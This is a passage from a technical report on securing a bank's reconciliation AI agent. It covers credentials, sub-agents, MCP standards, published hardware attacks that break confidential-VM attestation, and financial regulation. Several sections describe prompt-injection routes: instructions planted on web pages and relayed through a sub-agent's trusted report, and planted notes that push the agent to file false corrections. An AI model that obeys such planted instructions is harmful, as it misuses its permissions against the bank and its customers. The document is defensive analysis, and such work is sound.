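The most dangerous credentials in the table belong to people. Once the agent's credentials are this narrow, an attacker would gain more by targeting a clerk or a cloud administrator, so the bank should protect those people's logins at least as carefully as the agent's.

### Updates and emergencies

Updating even one library changes the enclave's measurement. If nobody has updated the KMS policy to match, the new version cannot get the identity key and the overnight run fails. The bank can avoid this by adding the new measurement to the policy before the release, so that KMS accepts both versions for a while. The bank must then remove the old measurement, or KMS will keep releasing the key to the old, flawed version.

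The policy could instead approve a signer, as with AMD's Identity Block, because AWS also measures the certificate that signed an enclave's image. But it would then accept every image the bank has signed with that certificate, including flawed ones. For a signing program that rarely changes, listing exact hashes is probably worth the extra work.

Administrators may be tempted to loosen these rules in an emergency. Suppose a faulty policy locks out the enclave while 600 payments are waiting. An administrator could restore service quickly by adding a policy statement without the attestation condition. Anyone with that role could then obtain the agent's identity key, and the bank could no longer be sure that entries under the agent's name came from the agent.

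It is safer for the bank to keep separate emergency accounts that let named employees work on the ledger directly for a few hours, with an alert to the security team each time someone uses one. Clerks would handle urgent payments by hand, and the rest would wait. Changes to the KMS policy should always need a second person's approval, even in an emergency.

### Sub-agents

The reconciliation agent might start a sub-agent to check a supplier's address. The sub-agent only needs to read that address. If it receives a copy of the main agent's credentials, it can also read the ledger and file corrections, and the ledger's log will not show which agent did so. With token exchange, the authorization server can instead issue a token that covers only the address lookup and names the sub-agent as acting for the main agent.

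Some platforms create sub-agents by cloning. Unikraft can copy a running sandbox, including its memory, in under 10 milliseconds, so the sub-agent starts where its parent was. The clone also gets any token in that memory and the private key needed to use it, so binding the token to the key gives no protection. Secrets in Unikraft's separate proxy machine are not copied, but the proxy has to distinguish the clone from its parent, or it will add the parent's credentials to the clone's requests.

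Narrow permissions for the sub-agent do not fully protect the main agent, which reads the sub-agent's answers. Anthropic warns that a main agent may trust a sub-agent's report more than raw text from a tool, because the report came from within its own system. An attacker could plant an instruction on a web page that the sub-agent reads, and the sub-agent could pass it to the main agent in a trusted report. The main agent would then carry out the instruction with its wider permissions.

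### The standards in late 2026

The IETF's working group on workload identity has adopted the AIMS draft by Kasselman and colleagues and replaced it with its own version. Adoption means the group has agreed to develop the text, which is not a finished standard.

The draft mostly combines existing standards. IDPro's *Assembly Required*, by one of the draft's authors, describes the field's problem as an "assembly gap" rather than a lack of standards. That seems right for workload identity, token exchange and bound tokens, which a bank can use today. It is less convincing for human approval, because Kasselman and colleagues themselves note that the existing protocol for asking a person's permission does not fit well when the question comes up mid-task.

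MCP is further behind, but its new specification, released on 28 July 2026, closes some specific security holes (Model Context Protocol, 2026). A client must now check which authorization server sent it a response, so that an attacker's server cannot collect codes meant for a legitimate one. A client's credentials also work only with the server that issued them.

Authorization is optional in the Model Context Protocol (MCP). Local MCP servers should take their credentials from their environment, which may put the secret on the same machine as the agent's code. The standard authorization method also assumes that a person approves access in a browser, so it doesn't suit agents that run unattended overnight. An official extension lets a program authenticate without a user, but it is off by default, according to the MCP documentation.

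Existing Model Context Protocol (MCP) servers rely on pasted API keys and long-lived refresh tokens, according to the protocol's roadmap of 16 November 2026. The maintainers have yet to finalise DPoP, a method of binding tokens to keys, and work on agent identity and delegation is at an early stage. They aim to publish the next specification on 30 March 2027, but the roadmap is not a commitment. A bank that connects its ledger through MCP before then will have to bind tokens to keys itself, for instance in the enclave that signs the agent's requests.

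### Misuse within the permitted scope

An attacker may not need to steal a token, because `ledger:read` would still allow a planted request for a supplier's full payment history. The row limit caps how much data such a request can expose. Issuing a separate token for each case, valid only for the supplier concerned, would reduce the exposure further. Some cases involve several suppliers, so the bank would need a way to widen the token for those.

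An attacker could also exploit the agent's permission to propose corrections by planting notes that lead it to file dozens of false ones, in the hope that a busy clerk approves one. Anthropic found that Claude Code's users approved about 93% of the permission requests they saw, and paid less attention as the requests increased. Many of those requests probably deserved approval, so the 93% is not an error rate, but a clerk who has to review a hundred proposals each morning is likely to become less attentive too.

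The bank can make the clerk's job easier by limiting which fields the agent can propose to change. To add the country code missing from the £48,200 payment, the agent needs permission to propose changes to address fields, but not to the account number. With that limit, when the agent confuses the two suppliers in York and tries to enter the wrong firm's account number, the ledger would reject the proposal before the clerk saw it. A person would have to handle genuine account changes from the start, which is slower, but these should be much rarer than missing country codes.

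## Attacks that have broken the hardware protections

A confidential VM relies on the processor to encrypt its memory and sign its attestation report. In 2025 and 2026, researchers defeated these protections on current server chips from AMD and Intel. Some attacks require physical access to a server, while others require only control of the host's software, which a cloud administrator may already have. A few infer the VM's secrets from how it uses shared hardware, without altering the VM.

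### Physical access

Anyone who taps the wires between a processor and a confidential VM's memory sees only ciphertext. TEE.fail, an attack disclosed in October 2025, extracts keys from that ciphertext using an interposer, a small circuit board that sits between a memory module and its socket. Earlier research had put the cost of such a set-up at about $170,000. *Poster* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) describes one that hobbyists could build for under $1,000 with second-hand parts, tweezers and a soldering iron.

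The attack works because server processors encrypt memory deterministically, so the same data at the same address always produces the same ciphertext. A program that signs a message looks up values in a table, in an order that depends on its private key. An attacker can work out that order, and then the key, by matching repeated ciphertexts. Intel's older design for personal computers used stronger encryption that did not have this weakness, but it could protect only 512 MB of memory. Intel gave up that encryption to protect up to 1 TB.

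Chuang and colleagues extracted the key used to certify attestation reports on a 5th-generation Intel Xeon machine. Its status was "UpToDate", so a verifier would have trusted it fully. With this key, they could sign a TDX report for any software on any computer. They also passed NVIDIA's checks while running GPU workloads without protection, by presenting an attestation report from a different computer as their own. On AMD's Zen 5 chips, they extracted signing keys from a confidential VM with ciphertext hiding switched on, because that feature restricts only the hypervisor and cannot stop a probe on the wires. They demonstrated each attack but reported no success rates.

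The attacker also has to take over the host's kernel. Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) reports that the attack takes three minutes. The Hacker News (2025) found no evidence that anyone had used TEE.fail outside research.

Battering RAM is cheaper, and lets the attacker change memory as well as read it. KU Leuven, where part of the team works, says the interposer costs under 50 euros. The device behaves normally at first, then redirects protected addresses to locations the attacker controls. According to The Hacker News (2025), this lets the attacker corrupt encrypted memory or replay old contents on DDR4 servers that use AMD SEV-SNP or Intel's older SGX. Intel (2025) describes the result on SGX as arbitrary read and write access. If the bank's agent ran on such a server, an attacker could restore the page of memory from before a clerk rejected a correction.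 AMD's Reverse Map Table is supposed to prevent this kind of replay. Battering RAM does not affect newer servers with DDR5 memory, but TEE.fail does.

### Control of the host's software

An attack that needs only the hypervisor and the motherboard's firmware defeats SEV-SNP on its own terms, because AMD treats both as untrusted.

In *FABRICKED*, Schlüter, Wech and Shinde attacked SEV-SNP at the point when the Secure Processor fills in the Reverse Map Table. The motherboard's firmware, which the operator controls, helps configure the network that carries data around the chip. The researchers changed that configuration so that the Secure Processor's entries never reached memory. SEV-SNP started without an error, but the table still held whatever the hypervisor had put there.

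They then used this access in two attacks. In the first, they switched on debug mode in a confidential VM after it had passed attestation, which let the hypervisor read and write all of its memory. Each attempt had an even chance of working and the VM could not detect a failure, so they retried until it worked. Over 1,006 runs, this took an average of 1.97 attempts and 1.59 milliseconds. In the second, they started an altered image and gave it the measurement of the genuine one, which worked every time.

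The researchers ran their tests on an AMD EPYC 9135, a Zen 5 chip, on their own motherboard. They did not try a cloud machine, because providers restrict firmware changes and a mistake could have ruined the server. This restriction stops customers, but it might not stop the provider's own staff.

*BREAKFAST*, by Giersfeld, Schlüter and Shinde from the same group at ETH Zurich, describes an attack that does not need altered motherboard firmware. The researchers tricked the Secure Processor into changing the chip's settings on the hypervisor's behalf, including the one that makes the chip check whether an attached device may access a confidential VM's memory. With that check off, they used an ordinary graphics card to write to protected memory. On both Zen 4 and Zen 5, they could switch on debug mode and forge measurements. The debug attack succeeded in all 100,000 trials and took 3.2 milliseconds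 on average. Forging the measurement also succeeded every time.

Giersfeld and colleagues paused the VM, switched on debug mode, copied what they wanted and restored the original settings before the VM resumed. A bank that repeated its attestation check might still miss the attack, because a report requested afterwards would show debug mode off.

StackWarp exploits simultaneous multithreading (SMT), a feature of many processors that lets one core run two threads at once. Zhang, Hornetz and colleagues (*StackWarp*, 2026) found an undocumented setting that lets a hypervisor on one thread shift the stack pointer of a confidential VM on the other. The stack pointer marks where a program's current working data are, so shifting it makes the program use the wrong data. They describe the effect as deterministic and demonstrated it on Zen chips up to a fully patched Zen 5. In four complete attacks,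 they recovered an RSA private key, logged in over SSH without the password and gained administrator rights inside the VM by two routes.

Intel's TDX has had software flaws too. *Security Assessment of Intel TDX with support for Live Migration* (2026), a joint review by Google and Intel, notes that earlier reviews found several vulnerabilities in the TDX module and that version 1.5 added 34,862 lines of code to it. Schlüter and colleagues wanted to test Intel chips for the flaw behind Fabricked but found the relevant mechanism undocumented. The smaller number of published attacks of this kind on Intel is therefore weak evidence that its design is safer.

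### The root seed on AMD's Milan chips

The most lasting damage is to Milan, the first generation of AMD chips with SEV-SNP. AMD wanted to ensure that an attacker who broke an old version of the Secure Processor's firmware could not sign reports that claimed a newer version. Each chip therefore has a secret root seed, and each firmware version receives a different value derived from it:

seed for version v = H applied (255 − v) times to the root seed

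Firmware version 5 gets a seed that has been hashed 250 times, and version 4 gets one that has been hashed 251 times. Version 5 can compute version 4's seed by hashing its own once more, but version 4 cannot compute version 5's because the hash cannot be reversed. AMD repeats this scheme for each layer of firmware. Only the boot ROM, the chip's permanent start-up code, is supposed to handle the root seed.

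In *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, Shen and Qin (2026) extracted the root seed using software alone. They loaded a flawed firmware version that AMD had replaced in 2021 and used it to run their own code on the Secure Processor. They could then recover the seed because AMD had blocked firmware from reading the seed's storage location but not from altering it. Two independent methods worked on the EPYC 7413. With the root seed, an attacker can sign a valid report for any firmware version, including versions AMD has not released.

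AMD told the researchers in April 2026 that it did not think any action was necessary, since the attack begins with a flaw that was already public. AMD's *MilanLaunchy Firmware Loader* (2026) calls the first step a legacy attack that is not possible on modern firmware. But the operator chooses which firmware the server loads, and a Milan chip cannot block the old version. AMD's answer would be sufficient if the attacker got only the old version's seed, because a verifier can reject reports from that version. An attacker who has the root seed, however, can claim to be running the latest firmware.

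### Observation alone

TDXRay recovers the text of prompts from an Intel confidential VM without decrypting any memory. To tokenise a prompt, the inference server looks up each fragment of text in a large table, and the route through the table depends on the fragment. Hornetz, Yavarzadeh and colleagues (2026) showed that a hypervisor can use page faults and the state of shared caches to track which parts of the table the server reads. The table is public, so the attacker can match each route to a token and reconstruct the prompt.

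In the reconciliation example, the prompt contains the remittance note, the supplier's name and the account number. A protected GPU does not help, because tokenisation happens on the main processor. Attestation does not help either, because the software and settings are what the bank expected.

Hornetz and colleagues recovered prompts to Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3. They tested Xeon processors from three generations, the Silver 4510, Gold 6526Y and 6736P, and found all of them vulnerable. In November 2025 they reported the vulnerability to Intel and the large companies that rely on confidential computing for private inference, including Anthropic, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

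Other attacks on TDX also rely on observation. *TDXploit* bypasses Intel's defence against running a VM one instruction at a time, and uses a single recording to recover the secrets that generate one-time login codes. Intel switches off the performance counters on the core that runs the protected VM, but *TELESCOPE* reads the counters on a neighbouring core.

### Why a forged report is worse than a stolen secret

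In the design described earlier, an attacker who copies the agent's ledger token from a confidential VM can use it to read at most 10,000 rows. The token expires after 15 minutes, and the bank can issue a new one.

An attacker who can forge reports is much harder to remove. The attacker runs the agent's software on an ordinary machine, answers the bank's nonce with a forged report and receives the token. When the bank replaces the token, it sends the new one to the same machine. It also sends the disk key, customer records and anything else it releases after a successful check. More frequent checks do not help, because the attacker can answer every new nonce. Tying the report to the encrypted connection does not help either, because the attacker can put any public key in a forged report.

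Forgery also casts doubt on past attestation records. The bank would have a correct measurement and a valid signature on record for every machine, protected or not, so an investigator could not use those records to work out which customers' data had been exposed. Memory encryption may still be working on every genuine machine, but the bank can no longer tell which machines are genuine.

The effect of a forged attestation report depends on whose signature the bank accepts. If the agent's identity key is in a Nitro Enclave, AWS's key service releases it only for a document that Nitro has signed, so a forged Intel or AMD report would not release the key. The bank relies on AWS's signing system instead, and a failure in that system would have the same consequences.

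### What the vendors exclude

| Attack | What the attacker needs | Vendor's position | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| TEE.fail | An interposer on DDR5 memory and control of the host's kernel | Outside the threat model (Intel and AMD) | None for existing chips |
| Battering RAM | An interposer on DDR4 memory | Outside the threat model (Intel and AMD) | AMD plans none |
| Fabricked | Control of the motherboard firmware and hypervisor | A firmware flaw | AMD released firmware in November and December 2025 |
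| BREAKFAST | Control of the hypervisor | Within the threat model | AMD released firmware in November and December 2025 |
| StackWarp | Control of the hypervisor, with SMT on | A flaw of low or medium severity | AMD has offered microcode since July 2025 |
| Milan root seed | Control of the server's firmware | No action necessary | None |
| TDXRay | Control of the hypervisor | Software inside the VM should prevent it (Intel) | A different tokeniser |

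A threat model defines which attackers a product should withstand. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) places TEE.fail outside SEV-SNP's threat model, and AMD's *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing* does the same for Battering RAM. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) repeats Intel's earlier position on physical attacks. In effect, both companies leave physical security to whoever runs the building.

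For a bank that rents from a large cloud provider, physical security is a reasonable defence against one danger, an attack on the bank's own server. An attacker would have to find the right machine among thousands, open it, fit an interposer and take over the host. Guards, cameras and staff checks make that difficult. The bank can't check those controls through attestation, so it has to rely on the contract and audit reports.

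The provider's physical security does not prevent forged reports, because the attacker can do the physical work somewhere else. An administrator at the provider could buy a Xeon server and extract its attestation key at home. At work, the administrator would start the bank's VM without protection and answer the bank's check with a report signed with that key. The verifier will accept the report if it accepts any genuine Intel chip.

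A bank that buys confidential inference may not know who owns the building where the model runs, and the provider may rent its GPUs from a smaller hosting company with weaker physical security than the large clouds. Two of the applications that Chuang and colleagues broke ran on protected GPUs, and one of those two was a front end for a language model.

The exclusion of side channels is harder to accept. The attacker in TDXRay is a malicious hypervisor, which is the threat a confidential VM is bought to guard against, and building security would not stop it. Intel's *TDXRay* (2026) says that software in the VM can prevent this type of attack by following Intel's guidance. That is a fair demand of people who write encryption libraries, but a bank usually installs an inference server that somebody else wrote for speed, and its staff have little reason to suspect the tokeniser. AMD's *TDXRay*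 likewise classes the techniques as known, documented and out of scope.

Vendors sometimes fix attacks that their threat models exclude. In August 2026, AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* (2026) announced firmware against a physical attack on the Secure Processor, though it stated that the attack was outside the threat model. AMD also accepted BREAKFAST as in scope, according to the attack's website, *BreakFAST* (2026). Because a fix for an out-of-scope attack may never come, a bank should plan as if there will be none.

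### Firmware minimums

The fixes for Fabricked, BREAKFAST and StackWarp protect the bank only if the provider installs them. The bank cannot install them itself, but its verifier can enforce the minimum versions that AMD publishes in AMD's *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration* (2026), AMD (2026) and AMD's *SEV-SNP Guest Stack Pointer Corruption Vulnerability*:

| Processor | Against Fabricked | Against BREAKFAST | Against StackWarp |
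|---|---|---|---|
| EPYC 9004 (Genoa, Zen 4) | SNP firmware 0x1C | Boot loader 0xC | Microcode 0x56 |
| EPYC 9005 (Turin, Zen 5) | SNP firmware 0x5 | TEE firmware 0x2 | Microcode 0x51 |

The values are in hexadecimal, and variants such as Genoa-X and Turin Dense have their own microcode numbers. The minimum value for each attack is in a different field of the attestation report, so a verifier that checks only one field could accept a machine that is vulnerable to the other two.

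Requiring a minimum firmware version works against Fabricked, even though Fabricked forges measurements. The attack replaces the measurement of the VM's image, but the Secure Processor still signs the report with a key tied to its real firmware version, so a verifier that requires the patched version will reject the report. This check fails against the Milan attack, because an attacker with the root seed can produce the key for any version.

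A fix can be ready months before AMD publishes the details of an attack. AMD had the microcode fix for StackWarp ready in July 2025 but published its notice in January 2026. It released the main firmware fixes for Fabricked and BREAKFAST in late 2025 and published the details in April and May 2026. The delay gave providers several months to update their servers, but during that time a bank could not know which version to require. A provider may also still lack the fix when an attack is disclosed. When researchers disclosed RMPocalypse, another attack on the Reverse Map Table, in October 2025, The Hacker News (2025) reported that Microsoft was still working on the fix for its confidential machines in Azure. A bank should ask its provider for advance notice of new minimum versions, and decide beforehand whether to stop the agent or accept the risk while it waits for a fix.

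### Shared threads and tokenisers

Switching off SMT removes the neighbouring thread that StackWarp needs. AMD's attestation report shows whether a VM's policy allows SMT, so the bank can enforce this choice itself. Updated microcode already blocks StackWarp, so the main benefit is protection against similar unpublished flaws. The bank would lose the second thread on each core, but that matters little for a signing program or a small agent, so it should probably switch SMT off for those. Switching off SMT would not stop TDXRay, which can observe the caches from another core.

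Hornetz and colleagues built a tokeniser to defend against TDXRay. Its memory accesses look the same whatever the prompt says, and it covers Llama 3.2's full vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens. The lookups are slower, but running the model still takes most of the time. A bank that hosts an open-weight model can adopt this method, while one that buys confidential inference should ask whether its provider has done so. It should also ask about the step that turns the model's output back into text, because the server uses a table there too.

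The VM also runs programs other than the tokeniser. A search through customer records, for example, can read memory in a pattern that depends on the customer. As a more general defence, Hornetz and colleagues suggest running a monitor inside the VM to detect the unusual numbers of page faults and cache misses that their attack causes. The monitor might detect the attack only after the attacker has read some prompts. A lasting solution needs new hardware that keeps the host's cache entries separate from the VM's.

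### Revoked certificates and retired chips

If AMD or Intel knew that somebody had stolen a particular chip's key, it could revoke the chip's certificate, and verifiers would then reject the chip's reports. But the company may not find out, because the thief has no reason to disclose the theft. Revoking individual certificates also works poorly for Milan, because anyone who controls a server's firmware may be able to extract the chip's seed. AMD would have to revoke the whole generation, and it announced no plan to do so in its notice about the attack's first step.

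The bank can act without AMD by setting its verifier to stop accepting the Milan key, because AMD certifies each processor family with a separate key. Renting newer machines without changing the verifier would leave the bank exposed, because an attacker could buy an old Milan server, extract its seed and send the bank a Milan report. A bank whose provider offers Genoa or Turin machines can make this change easily. Shen and Qin found that the first step of their attack does not work on those chips, because AMD added another check on the firmware.

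There is no such fallback for TEE.fail. Intel lists its 4th- and 5th-generation Xeons and the Xeon 6 as affected, and Chuang and colleagues say that Intel cannot change the memory encryption in existing chips with a microcode update. Software in the VM could avoid some of the leaks, but The Hacker News expects this approach to be expensive, and it would not protect Intel's signing software.

The bank can instead limit which chips it trusts. Chuang and colleagues suggest a list of processors known to be in secure buildings. An attacker would then need the key of a listed chip and have to open a server inside the provider's data centre to get it. This returns the danger to the case that the vendors assume. The provider has to supply the list and update it as it replaces servers, and the bank needs to see each chip's identifier, which AMD lets providers leave out.

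### Proof of Cloud

*Proof of Cloud* (Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to check a machine's location without a list of chips. The method combines the report signed by the chip maker's key with one from a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security chip that records what a machine loads as it starts. The cloud provider issues the TPM's certificate, and so vouches that the machine is its own.

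1. The confidential VM requests both reports.
2. The verifier checks the processor's report against Intel's certificates and the TPM's report against the cloud provider's.
3. It compares the start-up measurements that appear in both. If they differ, the reports may come from different machines, and it rejects them.

Someone with a stolen Intel key and a server at home could still forge the processor's report, but could not produce a matching TPM report with the provider's certificate.

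The proposal makes the data centre part of the trusted computing base. Rezabek and colleagues argue that a large provider would lose far more in reputation than it could gain by tampering with its own servers. This is persuasive for the company as a whole but less so for one dishonest employee. Most rented VMs have only a virtual TPM, whose security depends on the hypervisor beneath it. In the version for whole rented machines, the verifier also checks the hypervisor, so it protects better against a rogue administrator.

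Rezabek and colleagues built their prototype with Intel TDX on Google Cloud. Their method needs registers that can measure software after launch, which AMD's SEV-SNP does not yet have. A bank on AMD hardware therefore has to use a list of chips or rely on its contract.

The method may be most useful when the bank is the customer of a confidential service. A bank that rents machines directly from Google at least knows which company it is paying, but one that buys inference from a start-up has only the start-up's word that the GPUs are in a reputable data centre. Rezabek and colleagues describe an online bank's customers as being in the same position, because the bank knows where its workloads run and they do not.

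### Signatures and quantum computers

An attacker with a large quantum computer could forge attestation reports without any of these attacks. Shen and Qin state that AMD's chips sign their reports with ECDSA, an elliptic-curve signature method. The attacker could calculate the private key of any chip whose public certificate they had. US agencies already advise organisations to prepare to move to quantum-resistant cryptography.

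Existing AMD chips could probably make only part of this change. The chips derive signing keys from the root seed with hash functions, which quantum computers weaken much less. New firmware could in principle create a key for a quantum-resistant signature from the same seed, and AMD could certify that key. But the chips that Shen and Qin examined, up to Zen 5, use RSA signatures to check the Secure Processor's firmware, and a quantum computer could forge those too. The check begins in the boot ROM, which nobody can change after manufacture. Unless the boot ROM already supports another method, a complete migration would need new chips.

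The bank should ask AMD, Intel, NVIDIA and its cloud provider when they will offer quantum-resistant attestation and which current machines will support it. It can deal with its encrypted connections first, because an attacker can record the agent's prompts today and decrypt them years later. Attestation is less urgent because an attacker can't deceive a verifier this way until they can forge a signature.

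Stored reports are an exception. If the bank keeps attestation reports as evidence of what ran in 2026, their signatures will prove little once anyone can forge a backdated report. The bank can guard against this by hashing each report when it arrives and adding the hash to a log that nobody can alter. An auditor could then confirm that the report existed before forgery was possible.

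## What financial rules ask for and what firms have built

A bank deciding how far to rely on these protections also needs to know which of them the law requires. European law mentions encrypting data in use but allows firms to protect the data in other ways. Regulators elsewhere have mostly issued guidance, in which they ask firms to identify their agents, limit what the agents can reach and keep records, but let firms choose the technology.

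A supervisor can enforce a binding duty with an order or a fine. Ignoring guidance is not in itself a breach, but it may make a bank's choices harder to defend after a loss.

### Data in use under European law

The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), Regulation 2022/2554, sets binding rules for how banks, insurers and payment firms in the European Union manage their technology. It has applied since January 2025. The European Commission added detail in Delegated Regulation 2024/1774, which is also binding. Article 6 of that regulation, reproduced in Springlex's *Article 6 Encryption and cryptographic controls* (2024), requires firms to write and follow a policy on encryption. They must base the policy on an approved classification of their data and an assessment of their technology risks. It must have rules for:

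- encrypting data at rest and in transit
- encrypting data in use, "where necessary"
- encrypting internal network connections and traffic with outside parties
- managing cryptographic keys throughout their life.

Data in use are data that a program is working on, such as the ledger rows in the reconciliation agent's memory. If a firm cannot encrypt them, it must process them "in a separated and protected environment", or take equivalent measures to keep them confidential, intact, authentic and available.

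The firm first decides from its risk assessment whether it needs to encrypt data in use. If encryption is necessary but impossible, the firm can choose between a protected environment and equivalent measures, so it has no duty to buy TEEs.

Recital 9 is more lenient than the article. It lets firms use other security measures where encrypting data in use "is not feasible or is too complex", whereas the article allows them only where encryption "is not possible". Recitals are introductory passages that explain a law's purpose, and they can help to interpret an article but cannot override it. Suppose a bank's assessment finds that the agent's data need encryption in use, and its cloud provider rents out confidential VMs. If the bank declines them as too complex, it is relying on the recital. Its position would be stronger if its assessment had found, with reasons, that encryption was unnecessary.

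Article 6 does not define a separated and protected environment. Whether an ordinary microVM is good enough should depend on the threats in the bank's assessment. If the assessment lists a dishonest administrator at the provider as a serious threat, the bank would need a confidential VM or a machine under its own control. Using a confidential VM probably counts as encrypting data in use, although the processor must decrypt the data to compute on it.

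In December 2025 a software supplier asked the European supervisors whether DORA requires firms to encrypt data in memory. EIOPA's *3476* (2025), the published record from the EU's insurance and pensions authority, shows that the authority rejected the question without answering yes or no, on the grounds that Article 6 is already clear. The authority also declined to advise on the supplier's product. A salesperson who tells a bank that DORA requires confidential computing is overstating Article 6.

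The rest of Article 6 is relevant to the hardware attacks. A firm's policy must provide for changing its cryptography as cryptanalysis advances. A firm that cannot do this must adopt measures to reduce and monitor the risk, record those measures and explain its reasons. Intel cannot fix the weakness behind TEE.fail in existing chips, so a bank that relies on them to encrypt data in use should arguably record what it does instead, such as accepting reports only from processors in known buildings. Recital 9 also mentions threats from quantum computing, so the bank has a reason to plan for new signature methods.

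Article 21 of the same regulation requires firms to give users only the access they need and to limit shared accounts, so that firms can identify who did what. The article refers to users, not agents, but an agent that logs in with a clerk's password would plainly defeat its purpose.

### Contracts, audits and exit

DORA also regulates contracts with technology suppliers, including cloud and model providers. Under Article 30, every contract must state where the supplier will provide the service and process the data, and require the supplier to give notice before moving either. The contract must also cover data security, the return of data if the supplier fails, help during an incident, and the bank's rights to terminate.

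Stricter terms apply where the service supports a critical or important function, broadly one whose failure would seriously harm the bank's finances, services or compliance with the law. The bank, an auditor it appoints and its supervisor must then have unrestricted rights to inspect and audit the supplier, including on site. If an inspection would affect other customers' rights, the parties can agree on another form of assurance. The contract must give the bank a transition period during which the supplier keeps the service running. Article 28 also requires the bank to document and test an exit plan.

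The bank has to decide whether the reconciliation agent supports such a function. It might reasonably decide that the agent does not if clerks could process the returned payments by hand for a week. That decision would be hard to defend once the agent handled most exceptions and the clerks had moved to other work.

Audit rights let the bank verify things that attestation cannot show, such as the locks, cameras and staff checks at the data centre. If the bank buys inference from a start-up that rents its GPUs, a right to audit the start-up's offices will not help much, so the bank needs audit rights that extend to the company that houses the machines.

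Hundreds of banks cannot each inspect the same data centre. The Financial Stability Board (FSB) coordinates the work of financial authorities internationally. Its June 2026 consultation draft, *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, suggests independent auditors and pooled audits, in which several customers share one inspection. According to the draft, a firm whose provider will not disclose enough can test the system more before using it, restrict it to less important work, add human review or ask for warranties and indemnities. If these measures do not reduce the risk enough, the firm may decide not to use the provider.

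Attestation can make leaving a provider harder. In the design described earlier, the agent's identity key depends on an AWS key policy and a Nitro measurement, neither of which would work at another provider. Before leaving, the bank would have to create a new identity key elsewhere, calculate new measurements and get its authorization server to accept the new key. A confidential VM on AMD chips should be easier to move, because more than one cloud provider rents them, but different start-up firmware would still change the expected measurement. The bank should list these steps in its exit plan and rehearse them.

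The FSB draft allows manual work as a fallback. This may be the cheapest exit plan for the reconciliation agent, if the bank keeps enough clerks who know how to investigate a returned payment.

### The United States

On 17 April 2026, the three main federal banking agencies replaced their 2011 guidance on model risk, the risk of losses from relying on a flawed or misused model. The Federal Reserve published the new text as *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (SR 26-2). The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued it with Bulletin 2026-13, *Model Risk Management*. The guidance covers how banks should develop, validate, monitor and document models, including those they buy from vendors.

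A footnote excludes generative and agentic AI from the guidance because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". The guidance therefore covers a statistical model that scores payments for fraud, but not the language model in the reconciliation agent. It also excludes software that follows fixed rules with no statistical or economic theory behind them, such as a short program that compares the proposed supplier with the ledger.

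The same footnote adds that a bank's own risk management and governance should determine the controls for any system the guidance does not cover. An American bank therefore still needs controls for an agent despite the exclusion, but it has to work out for itself what they should be.

The guidance does not cover agents, and it would be a weak constraint even if it did. It sets no enforceable standards, and the agencies expect it to matter most to banks with over $30 billion in assets. They will not criticize a bank solely for departing from it, but they can act against violations of law, or against unsafe or unsound practices that result from poor management of model risk. If an agent leaked customer records, the bank's supervisor would probably rely on those general powers.

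The bulletin also rescinds the OCC's 2011 guidance and its handbook on the subject. A bank whose AI policy still cites those documents needs to revise it.

Since April, regulators have been moving to fill the gap. The agencies planned a formal request for information on banks' use of generative and agentic AI. In June, *US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies* (The Financial Express) reported that officials were questioning banks in writing and in conversation but were not yet prescribing what they should do. By October, regulators were stepping up efforts to contain AI risks, according to *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* (Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes, 2026).

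The most concrete step is the OCC's (2026) framework for bank examiners. It covers banks' ordinary business use of "Super Intelligence", the Trump administration's name for AI, including agents. Its listed activities include payments and operations, so it would cover the reconciliation agent. It has sections on permitted use, human control, vendors, cybersecurity, testing, auditability and internal audit, and an illustrative method for sorting agents into risk tiers. None of its section headings concerns hardware isolation or data in use. The framework gives a bank a good idea of the questions to expect, though it is not a regulation.

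Brokers have a separate regulator, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). Its 2026 oversight report, published in December 2025, warns that AI agents may act without human approval, exceed the authority their users meant to give them, or take so many steps that nobody can easily reconstruct a decision. FINRA suggests that firms monitor which systems an agent can reach, track its actions and restrict what it may do. The report creates no new obligations, but FINRA's existing rules on supervision and record-keeping apply when a firm uses AI.

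### Canada and the international guidance

Canada's banking and insurance supervisor, the Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions (OSFI), has published the guidance closest to the credential design described earlier. OSFI's July bulletin, *Generative and Agentic Artificial Intelligence* (2026), names shared and inherited credentials as a risk because they undermine accountability. It suggests giving each agent a unique identity, narrow permissions and short-lived credentials issued only when needed. It also suggests lists of permitted tools, gateways in front of internal systems, approval steps for high-impact actions and regular reviews of each agent's access.

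In the bulletin, OSFI says institutions "can consider" these measures, so it does not require a Canadian bank to adopt each one. But OSFI ties them to its existing guidelines on technology risk, outsourcing and resilience. A bank that gave all its agents one permanent password would probably have to explain how else it met those guidelines.

OSFI also suggests that institutions test what happens when an AI service goes down, keep a manual fallback, and require suppliers to disclose whether and how they use AI. The bulletin does not mention remote attestation or encrypting data in use, so a Canadian bank could follow all of it on ordinary virtual machines.

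The FSB published its final report on 15 October 2026. According to DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026), it contains 12 voluntary practices, four on governance across the firm and eight on managing AI systems throughout their life. After the consultation, the FSB added material on agents, documentation, transparency and suppliers. These parts matter most for the reconciliation agent, so a bank should not rely on the June wording for them.

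The June draft recommended least privilege for agents and their sub-agents. It also described access rights that change with context, so a system could withdraw an agent's access when the agent behaves unusually. Firms should document an agent's intermediate steps as well as its final result, and look for warning signs such as an agent reading more customer records than its task needs. In the reconciliation example, if the agent were sent to look up one supplier but read the records of 400, the ledger's query log would show the extra reads.

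In Britain, a public-private group called the Cross-Market Operational Resilience Group keeps a library of severe but plausible disruptions for firms to rehearse. In one scenario from the 2026 edition, an attacker uses generative and agentic AI to get around a firm's controls, creates staff accounts and uses them for theft and fraud. A bank that runs this exercise would find out whether its ledger can distinguish a real clerk, whose approval moves money, from an invented one.

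The Bank of England's Prudential Regulation Authority goes further than OSFI on data in use. In its 2021 supervisory statement on outsourcing, it expects banks to have robust controls for data in memory as well as in transit and at rest. As in the EU, banks choose which controls to use. In November 2025, the Monetary Authority of Singapore proposed guidelines on AI risk management that cover AI agents.

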